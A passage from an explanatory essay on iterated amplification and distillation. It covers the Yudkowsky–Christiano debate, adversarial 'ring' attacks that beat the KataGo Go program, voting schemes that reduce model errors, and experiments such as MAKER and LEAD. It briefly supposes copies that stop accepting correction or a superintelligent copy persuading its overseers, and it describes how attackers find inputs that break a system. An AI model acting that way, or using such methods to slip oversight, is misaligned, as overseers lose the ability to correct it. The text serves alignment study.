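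Silver and colleagues also rated the final network of the second run with and without search. It scored 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo of 2015. So distillation never caught up with amplification, just as the model in the 2018 amplification experiments always trailed the system it was imitating.

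In another comparison, the developers trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one and played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

### Where the standard comes from

In the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo succeeded because a precise formal score at the end of the search keeps the system aimed at winning. In his view, the search and the network only find good moves faster. To show what happens without a score, he imagined a recurrent network, which repeatedly updates its own internal state, that plays Go and chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, runs the first network from there for another 200 steps, trains a network to jump to the resulting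 state, and so on.

Yudkowsky assumed that the original stops improving at some point, however long it runs, so the fact that it was trying to win does not guarantee that each network will play better than the last. Beyond that point the procedure has no target, because no outside score shows whether the latest network plays better or worse. It has only the opinion the original settles on, or several opinions if it never settles.

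Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people, even those with only a short time to work, to converge eventually on good enough answers. On this view, improvement has a limit, and the case for IDA depends on a claim about human reasoning. If people who think for longer sometimes talk themselves into a mistake, amplification will produce the same mistake faster.

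Yudkowsky also conceded that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, and that relying on the human's judgment is what it would mean for amplification to preserve the human's aims. But in Christiano's plan each simulated person works for only a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples of people working for a month. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, living for one day each, would invent the wheel. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break intellectual work into small pieces, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

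The Go example works only if the recurrent network can't score games itself. A network that encoded the rules and could simulate a game to the end could determine the winner without an outside score. Go's rules are short enough to make this realistic, so the example shows only that something in the loop has to contain a usable standard, not that every closed loop drifts. For most of the questions people want to ask an overseer, nobody can write down such a standard.

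A comment on *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 thread in which Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, points out that AlphaZero's standard is unusual. If AlphaZero has a counterpart to IDA's human, it is a fixed calculation of who has won. This calculation takes in the whole board, is always correct, needs no help from the model, and can be influenced by the model only through its play. A human answering hard questions with the help of copies of the model has none of these advantages. The commenter proposed removing them from AlphaZero to see whether training became unstable, which would be a good test of Yudkowsky's point.

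Eric Langlois, who won part of the prize for a different argument, pointed out in the same thread that people using amplification will be tempted to turn it into a search by asking what an action would lead to and then how good that outcome would be. The method will fail if they misjudge some of the outcomes. This is tree search with human judgment in place of the value estimate $v$ and no equivalent of the game result $z$.

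AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, objects that people tend to judge a Go program only by how well it wins, which measures both its ability and its aims and makes them seem like one thing. AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence that repeated amplification and distillation can build skill, but it provides little evidence about whether they preserve a goal that no formula defines.

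### Inexact copies of people

Yudkowsky thought that imitating a human exactly would be harder than surpassing one. For example, it would be easier to build a program that could beat Shusaku, a 19th-century Go master, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his.

An imitation's errors matter more or less depending on their kind. Yudkowsky granted that a model known to behave exactly like Christiano, only five IQ points less clever, would be almost as safe as the original. But a model that merely passes for human in conversation might not be as safe, because it could differ in any way that people can't detect. Christiano granted that the imitations would make mistakes everywhere and might not be competent enough. He wanted a scheme in which such mistakes make the system less capable but not harmful. He said he would largely accept that the plan was doomed if someone convinced him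 that either inspection by a smarter overseer or reliable behaviour in the worst case was impossible.

The issue came up again in the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub). Edouard Harris asked readers there to imagine Bob, a clever person whom everyone trusts. If engineers could run Bob's brain a million times faster, he could spend a million years thinking about how to make AI safe. Since they can't, they might train a model to act as Bob would and speed up the model instead.

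Yudkowsky replied that nobody would have copies of Bob accurate enough for this until it was far too late. He said the imitations would be imperfect, and deadly once they were doing vast amounts of work. Harris took this to mean that the biggest risk is inaccurate copying, not Bob's character, even if the copying errors are random and nobody is exploiting them. Harris added that anyone able to copy Bob accurately enough would already have the skill to build a very powerful AI, and that someone else would have built one by an easier route years earlier. Yudkowsky said this version was closer to his view. He thought sufficiently complicated uses would eventually break even a perfect copy of Bob, but he expected the schemes to fail long before then.

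The part about random errors is consistent with how errors add up over long chains. If a task takes a million calls to the imitation and every call has to be right, an even chance of success requires an error rate below 0.7 in a million. Voting among copies can relax this requirement for sampling errors, but not for random errors in training, because every copy shares them. Developers could train several imitations separately and compare them, at several times the cost, but this wouldn't help with mistakes that the training method tends to produce every time.

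The argument is weaker on how bad the result would be. Random errors in an imitation of Bob could easily make its work useless, but Yudkowsky claims they would make it deadly, and the thread contains no estimate of how many errors, or what kind, that would take. The point about someone else getting there first concerns competition between developers. It would make the scheme pointless in practice, but it would not show that the errors can't be corrected.

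Hubinger agreed that the objection was fair against straightforward imitative amplification. He thought a model guaranteed only to behave like Bob isn't safe to amplify and probably isn't even safe to train. He proposed looking for a kind of model that actually aims to imitate and has no reason to deceive anyone, then working out how to train one. Yudkowsky thought finding such a model was the whole difficulty.

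### What the game's result failed to correct

An outside score doesn't remove every error either. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by much the same method as AlphaGo Zero, including training on the results of its games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the attacker, to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's own moves. It could look up how KataGo's network evaluated any position but couldn't see the network's parameters.

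Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. A second attacker, trained against the patched program with 14% of KataGo's training compute, found a much deeper weakness.

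This attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker loses to human amateurs, yet it won 97.3% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Amplification helped, but even this much didn't overcome the error in the network's evaluations.

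People could use the strategy too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players used the same approach to beat several other leading Go programs.

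KataGo's training games were scored correctly under the rules, but both sides had the same blind spot, so neither set the trap and the results did little to correct KataGo's evaluations. A contest between successive networks, like the one in AlphaGo Zero, could easily miss the problem for the same reason. An outside test corrects errors only in situations that arise in training, and self-play doesn't produce every situation that matters.

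### Attempts to repair KataGo

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trap was under way. This worked well against the original attacker. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, a network from May 2023 beat that attacker in 94.1% of games without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, using a slightly different ring.

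Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, revised January 2025). For the first, they spent nine rounds training a defender against the latest attacker, then training the attacker against the new defender. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's lead developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, also includes a result for the December 2023 network with more search.

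| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on trap positions, to May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
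| The same, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
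| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This brings a dead group of the attacker's stones back to life. All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. People find these variations equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to learn each one almost separately.

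The defences made attacks harder. The defender from the arms race lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had already met, and the separately trained attacker hardly ever beat it at 4,096 positions a move. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Playing only against an identical opponent may leave a program stuck with a way of judging groups of stones that works in nearly all its own games but fails on rings.

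All these defences still use the results of games to correct KataGo, but an attacker or a person has to find the games worth playing. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that more efficient ways of finding attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They also suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may hold up better.

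## Voting among copies: Christiano's design and a million-step test

Christiano had no equivalent of the result of a Go game for the questions he wanted IDA to answer. In 2016 he proposed a different protection, *reliability amplification*, which combines copies of a model to lower its failure rate rather than increase its ability.

IDA needs something like this because an answer that depends on many copies fails more often than any single copy. A few rounds of training on such answers could bring the failure rate close to 100%, even if it started out tiny.

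### Three copies and a conversation

Christiano assumed that an unreliable model behaves well with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and acts like an adversary with probability $\varepsilon$. In his design, three copies of the model discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then marks the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

Two bad copies can win the vote, but that happens only about $3\varepsilon^2$ of the time. A single bad copy turns up about $3\varepsilon$ of the time. If $w$ is the chance that its proposal wins, the new failure rate is roughly

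$$\varepsilon' \approx 3w\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, picking one of the three proposals at random makes $w$ one third and leaves the failure rate at about 1%. If the good copies recognise a bad proposal slightly better than chance, so that $w$ is one quarter, the rate falls to 0.78%. If they always recognise it, the rate is 0.03%, the same as for von Neumann's three circuits. Christiano hoped that any real advantage over chance would be enough, because developers could repeat the procedure. With $w$ at one quarter, nine repetitions would cut the failure rate more than tenfold but would require $3^9$, or 19,683, copies.

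Copies of a circuit have one correct output to agree on, but many questions have several good answers. Voting is harder when the good answers are scattered, whereas in the card example it was easier because the wrong answers were scattered. Christiano gave the case of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. Counting identical answers doesn't help, because the bad answer is as common as any of the good ones. The failure rate can't fall below 1% unless copies with different good answers can recognise each other's as good.

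Voting on a series of decisions is even harder. Suppose three copies are writing a long computer program and each has a different design in mind. All three designs may be good, but voting for one copy's first file commits the group to that copy's design. If that copy fails later, the other two can't carry on because they don't know its plan. To avoid this, Christiano proposed that the copies work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

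The copies also need to be about equally able. Two ordinary people probably can't usefully outvote a malicious superintelligence, because it can persuade them. Even if they reject its proposal, it can influence which of their two proposals wins and favour one with a flaw they haven't noticed. At least one of the three copies is bad about $3\varepsilon$ of the time, so if a bad copy is very able, consulting three copies could be up to three times as risky as trusting one.

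### What reliability costs

Copies that spend part of their time arguing have less time to think about the question, so reliability amplification probably lowers ability. Say it lowers ability by $\Delta$ and divides the failure rate by $R$, while ordinary amplification raises ability by $\Delta'$ and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$. Alternating the two makes the model both abler and more reliable only if

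$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

Amplification has to gain more ability per unit of log reliability lost than voting loses per unit of log reliability gained. Suppose ordinary amplification adds 3 units of ability and multiplies failures by 10, while a round of voting lowers ability by 1 unit. If each round divides failures by 3, about 2.1 rounds reverse the increase in failures and leave a gain of 0.9 units of ability. If each round only halves failures, reversing the increase takes about 3.3 rounds, and the model ends up less able than it started.

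Christiano thought the condition plausible but far from certain. If voting could turn $\varepsilon$ into something like $\varepsilon^2$, the condition would almost certainly hold for small enough $\varepsilon$, because squaring a small enough number more than offsets multiplying it by any constant. He regarded that as the best case and thought a reduction by a constant factor more likely. He also noted that the reliability of the human and of the training method limits what voting can achieve.

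Voting is most needed when the new model learns by imitation, since it then copies the overseer's failures. Christiano remarked that reinforcement learning reduces their effect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the overseer gives a wrong reward 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by at most 0.01, and a well-trained model should still avoid very bad actions. This works only for intermittent failures. If the overseer rates a bad action highly every time, the model learns to take it.

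### Questions that most copies get wrong

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If most copies fail on some question, voting makes failure on that question more likely. Suppose a model fails 80% of the time on one question in a hundred and 0.2% of the time on the rest, for an average of 1%. A majority vote among three copies almost eliminates failures on the easy questions but raises the failure rate on the hard ones to 90%. The average falls only to 0.9%, whereas it would fall to 0.03% if the failures were spread evenly across questions.

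Shah therefore guessed that Christiano meant another kind of failure, in which a copy stops being *corrigible*, or willing to accept correction, whatever question it is working on. One such copy could ruin a whole tree of deliberation, which would explain why amplification multiplies the risk. But Shah couldn't see what would cause such failures. If they depend on the input, some inputs should cause them nearly every time. If the model is corrigible on every input it can receive, it isn't clear why it would have any chance of failing.

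Christiano proposed *security amplification*, which makes the inputs that cause bad behaviour harder to find. He cared more about how hard they are to find than how many exist, because an input that nobody could find in a realistic search will rarely come up.

Christiano had in mind a method called *meta-execution*, which keeps any one copy from seeing the whole input. Suppose the model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy reads only "solitaire" and answers questions about that word, others do the same for the remaining words, and further copies combine the answers to work out what the phrase means without reading it. If the copies also vary their wording at random, an attacker can't easily make them write the phrase to each other. The phrase may still turn up by accident, but this causes only occasional failures, which voting can remove.

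The plan has large gaps. It addresses weaknesses that come from the human, but not any that training adds. Splitting up the evaluation might also never expose a wrong but convincing argument if the explanation of why it convinced the reader is convincing too, and so on at every level. Christiano raised this possibility, though he found it hard to think of a plausible example. A more basic worry is that copies passing small messages can carry out any computation, so an attacker could write an input that works as a harmful program, with each copy running a harmless-looking fragment. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own.

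### A threshold for repeated training

An invented example shows how voting and distillation interact over many rounds. Let $e$ be the model's chance of getting a question wrong. The overseer needs ten subanswers from the model, all of them right, so a single run fails with probability of about $10e$. Three independent runs vote, and their majority is wrong about $3(10e)^2$ of the time. Distillation then adds new errors at a rate $d$:

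$$e_{\text{next}} = 3(10e)^2 + d = 300e^2 + d.$$

The error rate stops changing when $300e^2 - e + d = 0$, which gives

$$e = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-1200d}}{600}.$$

The error rate can settle at a stable low level only if $d$ is below 1/1200, or about 0.083%. If distillation adds more errors than that, the error rate eventually grows however good the first model was. If $d$ is smaller, errors settle at the lower solution when they start below the higher one, and grow when they start above it. With $d$ = 0.0005, the two solutions are 0.061% and 0.272%.

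| Round | Error rate, starting at 0.2% | Error rate, starting at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170% | 0.320% |
| 2 | 0.137% | 0.357% |
| 3 | 0.106% | 0.433% |
| 4 | 0.084% | 0.612% |
| 5 | 0.071% | 1.17% |
| 6 | 0.065% | 4.18% |

The approximations break down once errors are common, but the second model's errors also increase under the exact formulas. The two models are trained identically and differ only in their starting points. In this example, IDA can correct errors without any outside test, but only if distillation is accurate and the initial model is good enough.

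Distillation has to be much more accurate when the overseer splits the question into more parts. With $n$ subanswers instead of ten, the limit on $d$ is $1/(12n^2)$. That limit is about 2.1% for a task that splits in two, like the card shuffles, and one new error in 120,000 for a task that needs 100 subanswers.

### Errors that every run makes

The three runs use the same trained parameters, so they probably wouldn't fail independently. Let $r$ be the share of errors common to all runs. The vote can't remove these, so the recursion becomes

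$$e_{\text{next}} = 10re + 3\left(10(1-r)e\right)^2 + d.$$

With ten subanswers, if more than a tenth of the errors are common to all runs, $10r$ is greater than 1 and the first term alone makes errors grow every round, however rare they are at first. If a fifth are common to all runs, errors at least double every round, and a rate of 0.01% passes 10% within ten rounds. Adding runs to the vote doesn't help, because it shrinks only the second term.

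Even a share as small as $r$ = 5% lowers the limit on $d$ from 0.083% to 0.023%. The 0.05% used in the table is then too high for any starting point.

Recent work on groups of language models describes the same limit in other ways. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), $N$ votes with correlation $\rho$ between them are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

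independent votes. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a hundred votes are worth about nine, and no number of votes is worth more than ten. With enough samples from one model, the accuracy of the most common answer approaches the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Shah's hard questions are the ones outside that share. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares voting with letting a single sequential run use the same growing budget. The error rate of each levels off, and with a large enough budget the better method is the one that levels off lower.

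Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who vote on a yes-or-no question and occasionally face a shared failure that raises their error rates. Suppose each worker errs 5% of the time normally and 80% of the time during a shared failure, and shared failures affect one question in fifty. A unanimous verdict is then wrong about once in 230 times, compared with about three times in a trillion if there were no shared failures.

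### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) have since shown, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, how well voting can work when most errors are independent. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading language models solved the puzzle fairly reliably with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

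MAKER calls a language model separately for every move. Each call includes the previous move, the current position and a complete strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. If it did, the model should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model answers with a move and the resulting position, and MAKER puts that position into the next call.

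For each move, MAKER keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. A sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer has $j$ wrong votes and $j+k$ right ones, and its probability is $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. The first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $j$ is. So the right answer's total chance of winning is also that many times the wrong answer's, and since the two add up to 1,

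$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

With $p$ = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about $10^{-4577}$. With $k$ = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of a perfect run is 34%. With $k$ = 4, it goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, and the chance rises to 98.9%. Raising $k$ from 3 to 4 takes about one more call per move. Meyerson and colleagues show that the margin needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

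The calculation depends on splitting the task into small steps. If a single call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy each, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 tries, and two runs would hardly ever produce the same sequence. Voting on one move at a time takes few calls because correct votes match.

### Models, costs and suspect answers

Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on a random sample of moves. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest mistakes, but GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, had by far the lowest projected cost among the commercial models. An open model, GPT-OSS-20B, would have cost even less, but the researchers found its hosting service less dependable than OpenAI's. Error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

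They chose GPT-4.1-mini, whose shorter answers were wrong roughly once in a thousand. They calculated that a margin of three votes would give it at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. That meant more than 3.1 million calls, but it cost thousands of dollars less than they estimated for the other commercial models. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A simpler rule, stopping as soon as any answer had three votes, would also have got every move right.

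MAKER also discarded suspect answers before counting votes. The error rate jumped to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words), often because the model had become confused and was repeating itself. MAKER therefore rejected answers longer than 750 tokens. It also rejected answers in the wrong format, including any whose new position didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. This disk rule is a small outside test, because the number of disks doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

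Discarding long answers hardly changed the average error rate, since there were few of them, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Before the filter, there were many more such moves than independent errors would produce. The worst case was move 10,241, which took 18 votes. MAKER lists the disks on a peg from bottom to top, and some copies misread a peg as having disk 14 on top when it was at the bottom. These copies all chose the same wrong move but described two different resulting positions. MAKER counted these as separate answers, which split the wrong votes.

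Meyerson and colleagues also checked independence before the main run. They gave the model the same 10,000 random moves twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. This rules out a large share of common errors, but not a small one. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors. If a tenth of those were common to both runs, the expected overlap would be one move, so finding none wouldn't be surprising. In the invented recursion, a shared fraction of one tenth is enough to stop errors from settling.

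MAKER's success applies to only part of IDA. The researchers specified the steps in advance and put a correct strategy in each prompt, so voting only had to keep the model following it. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the laboratory's own account, calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan". MAKER also involves no distillation. The same model answered every call, so a mistake in one answer could not be trained into the model that gave the next.

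Its copies didn't talk to each other either, whereas Christiano's confer before they vote. Conferring can help or hurt. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* notes that an agent with a correct step can give an argument the others can check. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which relates MAKER to the theory of error-correcting codes, excludes general debate from its analysis because the messages can be persuasive but wrong.

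### Tasks with harder steps

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model find the steps itself. Some copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and to combine the results, and other copies voted on the proposals. This is much closer to Christiano's design, because voters have to recognise a good proposal instead of counting identical ones. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But a multiplication problem has a single right answer, and the standard methods for finding it are well known.

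Voting did much worse on a puzzle that looks easier. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested several models on Checkers Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers must swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, which is only 168 for $n$ = 12. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a correct strategy, each call made one move, and the system voted until one answer was three votes ahead. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this method raised the success rate from 14% to 76% at $n$ = 11, but the success rate was only 16% at $n$ = 12.

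Nearly all the moves were easy, but on a few o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but left out a checker when writing out a long row of identical ones. Taking more votes on those moves made the wrong answer more likely to win. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, its error rate was at most 8% on every move in puzzles of up to 12 disks. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also usually got some moves wrong, but only in longer puzzles, at $n$ = 15.

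Pushkin and Abbé's system, LEAD, gets past many of these moves without an outside test. If several independent answers all agree, LEAD accepts that answer. Otherwise, it has the model write out eight moves at a time, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. In one example, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

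| Method, with o4-mini | Success at $n$ = 11 | Success at $n$ = 12 | Tokens per solution at $n$ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0.4 million |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

Pushkin and Abbé, who reported these results, also removed parts of LEAD to see which mattered. When the system no longer combined sequences from different starting points, success at $n$ = 12 fell to 4%. A model can therefore make the same error every time it answers one question, yet avoid it when it reaches the same point by another route, much as two ways of splitting eight card shuffles rely on different stored facts. The model already contained the information needed to correct the error, but repeating the same question couldn't retrieve it.

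Different models also found different moves hard, which suggests that a mixed group would share fewer errors. For this particular mistake, an even simpler remedy would be a program that counts the checkers, since the wrong rows were too short. MAKER's format check rejected positions with missing disks in the same way.

LEAD tries another route only when the first answers disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies a similar approach to whole lines of reasoning. Instead of counting final answers, a model examines the points where several agents' reasoning diverges and judges the evidence on each side, so a correct minority answer can be chosen. But if every agent makes the same mistake, their reasoning doesn't diverge there and the auditor has nothing to compare. Pushkin and Abbé ran into this problem when they tested LEAD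 on GPT-5.2 with $n$ = 17 initial answers. On some moves, all 17 often agreed on the same wrong position, and LEAD accepted it without a second check. They had to raise $n$ to 70 to make disagreement likely enough to trigger that check, and LEAD then succeeded 80% of the time.

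## Iterated amplification on algorithmic tasks, with reliable and failing overseers

MAKER and LEAD combine calls to a fixed model and never train it on the resulting answers. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran the whole loop, including distillation. They chose puzzles whose answers a computer can work out so that they could measure errors, but they never trained the amplified model on those answers.

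### Five puzzles

In each task, the model receives a set of facts and answers questions about them.

| Task | Given facts | Question | How the overseer splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A shuffle of 64 items | Where is an item after up to 63 repeats? | Do half the repeats, then the other half, plus one more if the number is odd |
| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions such as x = 3 or x = f(y, z), and a table for f | What is the value of x? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) |
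| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each six-digit binary string | What do the strings matching `0**1**` add up to? | Put 0 in place of the first star, then 1, and add the two sums |
| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there and add 1 |
| Union find | Several separate trees of points, with one labelled point in each | What is the label in x's tree? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for the label in that point's tree |

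The card machine in the earlier example always shuffled the same way. In the experiment, the model keeps getting new random shuffles, so it has to learn a method that works for any shuffle instead of memorising where each card goes.

Splitting a question eventually leads to what Christiano and colleagues call primitive questions, such as where a single shuffle sends item 5, or whether a link joins two points. The overseer gets the correct answers to these directly from the given facts, never from the model.

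### Four processes at once

A short program did the splitting, in place of a human. The training had no separate rounds. Four processes ran side by side:

1. The splitting program answered some questions with the current model's help, and the system recorded every decision the program made.
2. A second network, called $H'$, learned to predict those decisions.
3. $H'$ took over the program's role and answered many more questions, again with the model's help.
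4. The model learned to give those answers directly.

The second network is there to save the expert's time. In a real application, a person would replace the splitting program and couldn't supply millions of answers. Christiano and colleagues needed only 6,000 calls to the program for sequential assignments, 7,000 for permutation powering, 10,000 for wildcard search, 20,000 for union find and 24,000 for shortest path.

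For comparison, OpenAI also trained the model by ordinary supervised learning on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because generating each answer took between three and ten calls to both networks. OpenAI's stated goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

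The method saves expert time, but how much depends on how simple the splitting rules are. One rule covers every power of every permutation, and a few thousand examples are enough to learn it. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and they acknowledged that the experiment provides no evidence about whether people can split up interesting problems.

### From squaring to the 63rd power

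Write $\sigma(x)$ for the place where one shuffle sends item $x$, and $\sigma^k(x)$ for its place after $k$ shuffles. The overseer uses two rules:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

To find $\sigma^{13}(x)$, the overseer queries the model for where six shuffles send $x$, queries it again for where six more send the result, and looks up the last shuffle itself. It can find the second and third powers by lookups alone, before the model has learned anything. Powers 4 to 7 depend on the model's answers for powers 2 and 3, powers 8 to 15 depend on its answers for powers 4 to 7, and so on, for a total of five levels up to the 63rd power.

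Suppose the model, or student, fails to match its training target with probability $u$ at every level, and that these misses are independent. The overseer needs two correct answers from the level below, so the student's accuracy $s_d$ at level $d$ follows

$$s_{d+1} = (1-u)\,s_d^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s_d = (1-u)^{2^d-1}.$$

| Level | Powers | Overseer, $u$ = 1% | Student, $u$ = 1% | Student, $u$ = 0.1% |
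|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 100% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 4–7 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 8–15 | 94.1% | 93.2% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 16–31 | 86.9% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 32–63 | 74.0% | 73.2% | 96.9% |

The error rates are invented, but the measured curves had the same pattern, with the student always trailing its overseer.

The system can still improve because $u$ falls during training. Once $H'$ has learned the splitting rule, all the first-level targets are correct, so more training brings the student closer to 100% accuracy on that level. That makes the second-level targets more accurate, then the third-level ones. Wrong targets are also soon replaced, because the system used each answer about ten times before dropping it and generating new ones with the improved model. Answers about single shuffles come from a lookup and are always right, unlike in the earlier card example, where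 mistakes about them were permanent.

The distillation loss measures only whether the student agrees with the overseer, but in this task, agreement on every question is enough to make the student correct. At level 1 the overseer uses only lookups, so a student that agrees with it is right. The overseer is then right at level 2, so the student is too, and the same reasoning extends to level 5. It also applies to sequential assignments and wildcard search, where every question depends only on easier ones. A student that agreed with its overseer on every question could be wrong only if a lookup were false or a splitting rule were faulty.

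This only works if the student gets enough practice on the easy levels. Of the 62 powers from 2 to 63, 32 are at the hardest level and only two are at the easiest, so choosing powers at random would have given the student too little practice on the easy levels. Christiano and colleagues instead chose each of the five levels equally often. In a realistic application, someone would have to work out in advance which subquestions will come up.

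### Small puzzles first

The puzzles also grew during training, starting at size 8 (for example, shuffles of eight items). The size increased by one whenever the student matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Half of the puzzles were always at the current maximum size, and the rest were mostly smaller. Accuracy dropped at each increase and then recovered. The supervised models also needed a schedule like this, so it doesn't explain how amplification worked without an answer key.

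The schedule may influence what the student learns, though. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network also used here, on nested mathematical operations and found that the training curriculum changed which algorithm they learned. Something similar could happen in amplification, because the student sees only questions and final answers. Christiano and colleagues expected the student to learn methods unlike the overseer's and saw this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient.

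It also means that we can't use the way the overseer splits a question to predict how the student will behave on questions outside the training distribution.

### How much of this was selection

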